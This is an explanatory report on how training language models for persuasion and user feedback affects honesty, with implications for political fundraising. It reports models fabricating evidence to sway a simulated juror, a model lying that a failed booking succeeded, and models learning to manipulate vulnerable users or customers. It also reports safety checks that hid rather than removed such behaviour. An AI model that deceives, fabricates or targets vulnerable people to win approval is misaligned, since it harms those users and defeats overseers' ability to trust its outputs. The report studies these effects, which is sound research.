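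El and Zou define "disinformation" as any number or quantity that the source did not contain. For example, a post by a trained Qwen or Llama model about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths where the article had at least 78. This definition would include a correct figure from outside the source and exclude a false claim without a number. They define "populism" as charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in an accurate statement. When they checked 100 messages by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 88.

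They also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more choices, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation still rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback, but it fell with rejection fine-tuning. How much a model makes up therefore depends partly on who is in the simulated audience.

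### The check with real shoppers

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on 38 people. They showed them pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated shoppers.

El and Zou estimated the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1 in 6,000, but they treated the 925 choices as independent, even though each person answered about 25 questions and the choices covered only 49 products. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the result would be 2.3 standard errors from an even split instead of 3.8. That would still be reasonable evidence that the training worked on people, at least for shopping. El and Zou did not run a test with people for elections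 or social media.

The check also did not measure whether deception helped. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49, so flagged misrepresentation can explain very little of the model's advantage. Llama seems to have learned to write more appealing descriptions and, largely separately, to have become slightly less accurate. If so, a seller could reject the few false pitches and keep nearly all of the gain.

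### Persuading a simulated juror

The models invented far more in an experiment that rewarded persuasion more directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built courtroom games from 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror who had not seen the list.

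The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The researchers used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = juror's final probability of guilt − juror's starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

Some prosecutors trained against a neutral juror who started at 50%, and others against a stubborn juror who started at 10% and was told to discount weak arguments. The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100.

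Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

The training also made the models much less honest. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The count included only specific inventions, such as a named witness, a document, an object or a date, and left out exaggerated rhetoric. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, set decades before surveillance cameras existed, the trained Qwen3-4B cited footage from one in a pub.

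The models also used false information more often when the juror was harder to convince. After training, Qwen3-4B did so in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. If this carried over to fundraising, a model would make more false claims to tired donors than to new supporters, much as campaigns escalate when an appeal stops working.

The fabrication spread to tasks outside the training. Wei and colleagues had the trained models play a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many fabricated claims in these roles as it had before the courtroom training. A vendor that trained a model on fundraising might therefore find that it also writes less reliable policy summaries.

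### Honest arguments also worked

The researchers sorted persuasion into 42 strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable. Across 8,800 games, they looked for links between each strategy and the juror's final belief, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and its instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly linked to success. Several honest strategies, including logical argument, were also linked to success.

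The reward depended only on how much the juror's belief changed, so a sound argument and an invented witness with the same effect received the same reward. A model trained this way will use more of whatever works and is easy to find, and inventing evidence is easy because it doesn't require studying the case. This resembles the toy example in which misleading variants score higher on average, except that here the advantage was observed in an experiment rather than assumed.

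However, the experiment gave fabrication an unusual advantage. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". A juror who followed them had to believe the surveillance video existed. Real people are more suspicious, but a donor can't check whether a matching offer exists either, so the setup does partly resemble fundraising.

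Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. Models from later in training accepted more of the false claims than earlier ones, and all of them did worse when the question came in the middle of the trial. Training on persuasion seems to weaken a model's ability to recognize its own inventions, so a campaign that uses the same model to write an email and then check its facts may get an unreliable check.

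### What safeguards cost in persuasiveness

Wei and colleagues tried four ways to discourage the prosecutors from using forbidden strategies. The first was to list the permitted and forbidden strategies in the instructions. Before training, this reduced the use of forbidden strategies by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B, but the effect faded as training went on. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it anyway.

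The second safeguard was to train the models on examples of honest persuasion first. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, cut the use of forbidden strategies by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. Examples the models wrote themselves cut it by 19% and 27%. Much of this benefit also disappeared once the models were trained for belief alone, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. Neither safeguard changed the reward, so they set no lasting limit on how persuasive or dishonest the models became.

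The third safeguard did change the reward, by subtracting 0.3 for each forbidden strategy in a game. The table shows how the models changed during training against the stubborn juror, with Qwen3-4B first and Qwen3-8B second:

| Reward | Forbidden strategies | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | More than 25% higher | 76% and 132% higher |
| Belief with penalty | 57% and 55% lower | 27% and 26% higher |
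| Belief with penalty, after examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72% and 61% lower | 31% and 49% higher |

The rows use somewhat different starting models and instructions, so the comparison is approximate. The penalty made the models more honest, and they still became more persuasive than before training, but by less than half as much as with the unrestricted reward. A campaign focused on this month's donations would see that as a large loss.

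The penalty worked better against coercive strategies, such as dictating the verdict, than against false claims and distortions. This limitation matters for fundraising, where false deadlines and matching offers are a large part of the problem. The same model played the juror and checked for forbidden strategies, both in training and in the final count, so the prosecutors may have learned to make up claims that it missed. This is less of a concern because human reviewers agreed with 95% of its judgments in a sample of 30 games, some of them from models trained with the penalty.

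The last safeguard was training the models to recognize fabricated evidence. They became nearly perfect at this but still used almost as many forbidden strategies as before, so the ability to recognize false claims did not stop them from making such claims when doing so was rewarded.

Even the strictest of these safeguards would allow much of modern fundraising email. The list of acceptable strategies includes time pressure, scarcity and appeals to guilt, fear and anger. A subject line such as "FINAL ATTEMPT" would pass unless the deadline behind it was false. Catching false deadlines requires something like the courtroom's evidence list. A campaign could list its real deadlines, the terms of any matching offer and its latest fundraising totals, and reject any draft that states facts not on the list.

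### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that tested whether a model would learn to treat some people worse than others. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users, similar to a chatbot's thumbs up and thumbs down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more like it had in the best-rated sixteenth and less like it had in the worst-rated sixteenth.

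The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in most settings. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking software failed. Users gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it played a therapist for people struggling with problems such as gambling, drugs or violence. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

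The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged the 2% to do harmful things and gave the rest sensible answers.

The model could learn whom to manipulate from a profile detail that predicted users' ratings, even if the profiles did not mention gullibility. In one version with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, the susceptible users' profiles suggested that their favorite color was red, while the others' suggested blue. The model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility.

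When susceptible users and other users began conversations in exactly the same way, the model could tell them apart only by their replies. In that test, where half of the users were susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. If the error rates stayed the same but only 2% of users were susceptible, then out of 1,000 users the model would manipulate 15 who were susceptible and 196 whom it had misidentified as susceptible.

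A model trained on ratings would probably learn to avoid so many mistakes. Suppose that manipulation gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. Manipulating a user then raises the model's expected score only if that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to make that the case. The profiles in the experiment were clear enough, but vague hints in a short conversation usually would not be, so a rare group is safer when its members are hard to recognize.

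### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, but these did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. The model that manipulated 2% of users scored about the same as before training, because the tests did not include the clues that triggered the behavior.

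The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it backfired. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Users who gave up on the trip never found out about the error, and the filter usually failed to remove these conversations.

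The toy example of misleading drafts shows why partial checks can have this effect. One draft in ten was misleading at first, and training with β = 0.5 raised that to 45%. Now suppose that a checker subtracts exactly enough to cancel a misleading draft's advantage, but recognizes only half of such drafts. The three kinds of draft then appear in these proportions:

honest : misleading and recognized : misleading and missed = 0.9 : 0.05 : 0.05 × e²

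Since e² is about 7.4, the last number is 0.37. Misleading drafts fall from 45% of the total to 32%, so the checker does some good. But the misleading drafts it cannot detect rise from 23% of the total to 28%. Anyone who measured progress with the same checker would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### What later work has found about targeting

Many newer models will single out vulnerable people without being trained to, if a business gives them a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant. They first checked which of two options each model normally recommended, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. One model always recommended the refund until it was told to promote the voucher, and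 then it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

To separate targeting from ordinary selling, the researchers used a difference-in-differences like the one in the study of weekly donation boxes:

targeting = (rise in exploitation after vulnerable messages) − (rise after matched messages without the vulnerability)

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles against them in this sense. The effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money troubles for the nine open models together. It was 19.4 and 21.6 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the test. Having no one to talk to made no difference, though, and customers who admitted knowing little were treated slightly better than those who said they were well informed.

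The results for OpenAI's models suggest that developers can prevent much of this. GPT-4.1-mini behaved like the open models. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal less often and was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who were not. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instructions. The test used single replies to invented customers, and nobody trained the models to sell, so it doesn't show what GPT-6.1-sol would do after training on sales or donations.

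Outsiders can catch some of this behavior from the conversation alone. Software trained on examples separated exploitative pushes from ordinary ones 79% of the time when given only the assistant's reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. When the business told the assistant to hide its goal, the software could still detect the exploitation, but it could barely detect whether the business had caused it.

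### Donors who sort themselves

The 2% in the therapy experiment resemble the small group of donors, many of them elderly, who give repeatedly to spam PACs. But those donors identify themselves by responding to an email that everyone receives, so the sender does not have to recognize them first.

A model that could choose a message for each person would do better. In the earlier example, a list had 10,000 people susceptible to pressure and 990,000 who were not:

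| Who gets which email | Donations from the susceptible | Donations from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the calm email | 200 | 396 | 596 |
| Everyone gets the alarming email | 500 | 198 | 698 |
| Only the susceptible get the alarming email | 500 | 396 | 896 |

Targeting raises 28% more than sending everyone the alarming email. It also hides the alarming email from 99% of the list, including most of the people who would complain about it. Journalists and researchers who sign up for emails but never donate, as in the Princeton study, would probably see only the calm version and so underestimate the manipulation.

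Campaigns also have better clues than a favorite color. They know how often each person has donated, at what time of day, and how soon after an email. Someone who gives several times a day is far easier to spot than a user in a short chat. Through AI texting services, campaigns also learn what people say about their worries.

The comparison fails in some important ways. The researchers made 2% of the simulated users reward harmful advice, whereas frequent donors may be contented supporters who would give just as much to an honest appeal. The simulated users also gave low ratings to answers they disliked, which taught the model to behave well with most of them. Donations are a weaker signal of dislike, because an offended supporter and one who never opened the email both give nothing. A fundraising model might therefore be less selective than the therapy model and send alarming messages to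 many people who dislike them.

### Do simulated audiences predict real ones?

The strongest evidence that simulated people respond like real ones is El and Zou's test with shoppers, where the simulated and human results nearly matched. Other studies are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The models had to judge whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. Half of the replies had, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audience, had the lowest agreement with people after correcting for chance.

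A judge this weak can still improve a model over many comparisons, as AdLlama's reward model did with 57% accuracy. That may be how El and Zou got a real improvement using simulated shoppers that imitated people poorly. But the model will also learn the judge's consistent errors. Chen and colleagues found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A model trained on simulated donors might therefore learn to invent statistics and experts, while one trained on real donors might learn to sound more desperate.

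The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. This weakens the common check of training against one simulated audience and testing on another. Wei and colleagues found similar results when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, but that mainly shows the prosecutors' methods work on other language models.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 people with versions of them simulated by six models. The models changed their positions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and they could not predict which comments each person would find most convincing. The failure to predict convincing comments matters more for training, because training depends on ranking one message above another.

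In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), whether training helped depended on the user simulator. Among 283 participants, an assistant trained with a model playing the user won 51% of comparisons with the original, so it was no better. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Large fundraising firms have years of real responses and could build the second kind of simulator. That would probably make training more effective at raising money, but it would not make the messages more honest unless honesty was also rewarded.

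The harms are harder to extrapolate than the gains, because counting manipulative messages does not measure how many people they affect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models on people in the US, the UK and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang, Li and colleagues, it found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. Six invented facts in a donation email might persuade no more people than one, or might make readers suspicious. El and Zou suggest that using real people in training could discourage fabrication, since they can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims. But donors rarely have such knowledge about deadlines and matching offers.

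### Small models and current ones

The models in these experiments have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Size made little difference to the overall pattern within that range. Wei and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model, and Williams and colleagues saw harmful behavior increase in Google's Gemma 2 models at all three sizes they tried.

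A stronger model may have less need to invent evidence because it can find more honest arguments, but it can also invent evidence that is harder to detect. Without further training, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 combined persuasion with honesty about as well as the best of the small courtroom models. However, Wei and colleagues also cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5 used dishonest or coercive tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Neither result shows what would happen if someone trained these models to raise money.

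Companies that sell access to their models can refuse such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job as election-related, although it allowed the sales and social media versions. A campaign vendor training its own model to write messages would probably use an open model similar to those in these experiments. It would not need much computing power, since El and Zou's full set of training runs and tests took about 75 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for three days.

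## Experiments on real people: what makes AI persuasive

Moore, Goodman and colleagues found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) that language models given an ordinary prompt to play an audience do not change their beliefs the way people do. Several teams have run trials on people instead, some with tens of thousands of participants. Most of these trials measured political opinions, and a few also measured donations.

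### What testing gained campaigns before AI

Campaigns test persuasive ads as well as fundraising emails. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Three of its authors work for Swayable, which sells such tests, but the archive is complete, so campaigns could not withhold disappointing results.

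The average experiment compared about four ads. If the ads' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical ad. The last column uses this to estimate what a campaign would get from a test that always found the best one:

| Election | Average ad's effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between ads | Best of four ads |
|---|---|---|---|
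| 2018, races below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |

A perfect test would therefore make an ad about 40% to 70% more effective, and a noisy test with a correlation of 0.5 would achieve half that gain. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the surveys measured effects right after people watched the ad. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign, but their simulations still suggest that campaigns should spend more than 10% of their media budgets on testing. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections, none of which changes a conclusion.

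Testing may improve fundraising messages more than it improves ads. In the Obama campaign's June 2012 test of 18 variants, the winner was projected to raise 2.8 times the average. The best of 18 ads from 2018 would be only about 2.2 times as effective as the average ad, though the Obama test was probably unusually successful.

Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether general rules could replace testing. They coded each ad for features such as negative tone, new facts, emotion and the type of speaker. These features explained very little of the difference in the ads' effects, and those associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not in 2020. Campaigns that cannot predict what works have reason to keep testing and to doubt that a rule learned in one setting will hold in another.

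### Conversations with 19 models

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published it on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). In three experiments described in the preprint, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that was trying to change their view, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

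Both models moved opinions further in conversation than with a fixed 200-word message. The difference was 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that a fixed message moved people by about seven points and a conversation by about ten. Some of the difference may come from the time spent, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and 200 words take about one minute to read.

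A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. People also responded differently, which the averages don't show. Moore and colleagues recorded the beliefs of 84 participants after every message. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then went partway back.

### A message test at every turn

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make the models more persuasive. One of their methods resembles an automated A/B test:

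1. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. This was the reward model.
2. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The system uses a prediction instead of a test sample, so it can run a new test for one person at every turn. In a seven-turn conversation, the reward model compares at least 84 replies. Unlike Meta's training of AdLlama, this method leaves the writing model unchanged and only selects from its replies.

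The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. The reward model made no detectable difference to them in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another.

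The earlier formula for the benefit of testing helps to explain the gap. In percentage points, the gain from choosing one reply is roughly

gain = *r* × *m*(*n*) × *s*

where *r* and *m*(*n*) have the same meaning as before, and *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would make *s* small. Writing more candidates does little to make up for that. The second of the experiments with commercial models used 20 candidates instead of 12, but this raises *m*(*n*) only from 1.63 to 1.87.

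The team also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. A persuasive conversation contains many sentences that didn't help persuade, and a model that imitates it learns those too.

### Facts did more than personal details

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry is how AI will persuade, added 0.43 points on average in these experiments and never more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions, they also used details such as age, education and party to train the models or choose replies.

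This result covers only the choice of arguments. Fundraisers can also use personal data to decide whom to ask, when, and for how much. Past donations probably help more with those decisions than age or party helps with choosing an argument.

The instructions made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. The most effective prompt, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The moral and listening strategies did worse than the basic prompt.

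Models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. This is the clearest difference from campaigns' alarmist emails, which contain few facts and a lot of pressure. However, none of the eight strategies used a deadline or a warning of imminent defeat, so the experiment doesn't show that facts would have persuaded people more than those tactics.

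### More persuasive and less accurate

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample of messages, its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
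|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts | Higher | 56% against 70% in one experiment, 72% against 82% in another |
| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with that of March 2025 | 3.50 points higher | 12.5 points lower |
| Using the reward model with Llama | 2.32 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |

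False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Telling the large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

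A more likely explanation is that making more claims was more persuasive, and models that made more claims got a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

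Testing can also select misleading messages in this way. The calculation in the toy example is the same whatever makes misleading variants score higher. If long lists of claims win and also contain more errors, a campaign will send more errors even if readers find false claims no more convincing than true ones.

People also seem to be poor at noticing the errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. An audience that can't recognize false claims can't reject a message for being dishonest, so any check on honesty has to come from the sender.

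### Newer models against debaters and campaign ads

The same 2026 study tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against expert humans. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

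The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, with a wait of about a minute and a half before each, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. For fundraising, this suggests that AI has less of an advantage in a short text message than in a long chat or email, because a text has room for fewer claims.

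Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign ads. In August 2025, they showed some people a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the issue with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. A seven-turn conversation takes much more attention than a short video, so this comparison of formats doesn't show that AI would write a better ad.

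The experiment also casts doubt on whether telling a model to use facts generally makes it more persuasive. That instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with it, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. From the two experiments together, they conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and substantially hurts GPT. In the earlier UK experiments, two of OpenAI's models had gained the most from it. A strategy that works in one setting may fail in another, as with the features that Hewitt and colleagues coded in ads.

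### Which stage of training helps

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested ways of training the writing model itself in an October 2026 study of 835 Americans. Each participant read texts on ten political issues, either neutral ones or ones that a model had tailored to the participant. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in three stages:

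- **Conspiracy pages.** The model learned to imitate web pages about conspiracies, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive. Its texts changed opinions by 0.103 on the study's scale, compared with 0.056 for the neutral texts.
- **Persuasive arguments.** The model then learned to imitate arguments from an earlier persuasion study. Its effect rose to 0.178.
- **Preferred arguments.** Finally, it learned to favor the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. Its effect was 0.185, and the small increase could easily be chance.

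The last stage is the closest to training on A/B tests, but its failure is only weak evidence that such training wouldn't make AI more persuasive. The margin of error includes a further gain of about 0.06, nearly as large as the 0.075 from the second stage. The pairs also came from the same data as the arguments in the second stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the last stage useless.

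Imitation helped here, whereas it had done almost nothing for Llama in the UK experiments. This may be because the French team started with a model trained on conspiracy pages, which had more room to improve than the UK team's model, trained for ordinary conversation. The French study also calls for caution because the researchers did not register their plan in advance. In addition, GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, although a fixed message from GPT-4o moved people by about seven points in the UK.

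### Changing minds and getting people to act

Someone who agrees with a campaign may still not donate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether agreement and action are related. AI models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they submitted their names and email addresses on a petition website.

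The conversations raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants could also give part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 to the group behind the petition. Those who had talked about the petition gave 8 pence more on average than those who had talked about a neutral subject.

The AI versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and prompts, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on so few comparisons. In the second experiment, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.79.

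Factual prompts lost their advantage when the goal was to get people to sign a petition rather than change their opinions. In the first experiment, prompts to provide facts about the issue had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing. In the second, facts about the issue still raised signing by 16.2 points, but this was the smallest increase among the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

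The conversations changed opinions most among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing most among those who already did. Most people on a fundraising list are like the second group. They don't need reasons to prefer their own party, so a test on them will favor messages that turn existing support into a donation.

### AI against professional fundraisers

The most direct evidence on donations comes from the last experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations with participants, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

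Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. The three-to-one ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 pence. The canvassers were also working in writing, where Claude can produce several paragraphs in an instant.

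The researchers had told Claude to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The result shows that a factual appeal can raise money, which matters for campaigns that assume they have to frighten people. But the experiment tested only one AI strategy, so we don't know whether an emotional or urgent appeal would have raised more or less. Participants also thought that Claude had done more than the canvassers to help them plan their donation and commit to it, so the facts may not have been the only reason Claude's appeal raised money.

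The effect on giving didn't last. When the researchers gave participants another £1 in September 2026, about four and a half months later, neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much participants donated. In the study's opinion experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign that judged the donation conversations by their immediate results would have greatly overestimated their value for future fundraising.

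All of these experiments also paid people for their attention. Participants in the donation experiment earned about £12 an hour and typically spent ten minutes in conversation. Supporters who receive a campaign text can ignore it, and one texting company's figures imply about one conversation for every 100 texts. At that rate, even a model that tripled donations per conversation would not affect the other 99 recipients.

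### Why a donation test may reward urgency

An opinion survey asks everyone the same question right after the message, so a sender gains nothing by hurrying people. A first-hour donation test counts only those who act quickly. Suppose that a campaign sends a factual email to 10,000 supporters and a deadline email to another 10,000. In each group, 200 people would have given at some point that month anyway. (These numbers are invented.)

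| | Factual email | Deadline email |
|---|---|---|
| First hour: people who would have given anyway | 20 | 90 |
| First hour: additional donors | 20 | 10 |
| **First-hour total** | **40** | **100** |
| Month: people who would have given anyway | 200 | 200 |
| Month: additional donors | 60 | 10 |
| **Month total** | **260** | **210** |

The deadline email wins the first-hour test by a wide margin, but the factual email brings in 24% more donors over the month. Most of the deadline email's apparent success comes from donations that would have arrived later anyway.

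Urgency can also produce real gains. Some supporters mean to give but forget, and a deadline may prompt donations they would otherwise never have made. The success of planning in the petition experiment is consistent with this, since a plan also helps people do what they already intended.

The donation experiments with AI could not separate these effects because everyone already faced a deadline. Participants had to decide what to do with their bonus before the survey ended. A campaign could separate the effects by randomly assigning the two emails and counting donations for a month instead of an hour.

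## Rules on what fundraising messages may say

US law has no general requirement that political fundraising messages be true. Prosecutors can charge outright fraud, and federal law forbids some impersonation, but private donation platforms, email providers and phone carriers set most of the limits on the wording of emails and texts. In August 2025 ActBlue adopted rules on the messages themselves, four years after it restricted pre-checked recurring donations.

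### ActBlue's rules on impersonation and matching offers

Platforms had faced pressure over false matching offers since at least August 2021, when 50 progressive digital professionals wrote to the fundraising platform EveryAction and its main owner, according to Axios' *Party platforms pressed over deceptive fundraising* (2021). ActBlue announced its new rules a few days after Bonica published his analysis of the Mothership network. ActBlue's chief executive warned clients in an email that people who feel bombarded or misled often stop giving altogether, as quoted in Sifry's *Bad News and Good News on the Fundraising Front* (2025). No single group's tests measure this loss, which groups share.

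The rules took effect on 20 August 2025 and are part of ActBlue's account use policy, last updated on 1 October 2026. Groups that raise money through the platform have to meet these conditions, among others:

- They may not pose as someone else, or use a Democratic candidate's name or picture without permission, except to criticize, oppose or compare.
- They must give their full name or usual acronym, and make clear whether the money goes to a candidate or an organization.
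- They may not make "false or unsubstantiated claims". The policy's examples are fake voting records, expiring memberships that never existed, and unverified matching offers.
- They must let people opt out and must honor those requests promptly.

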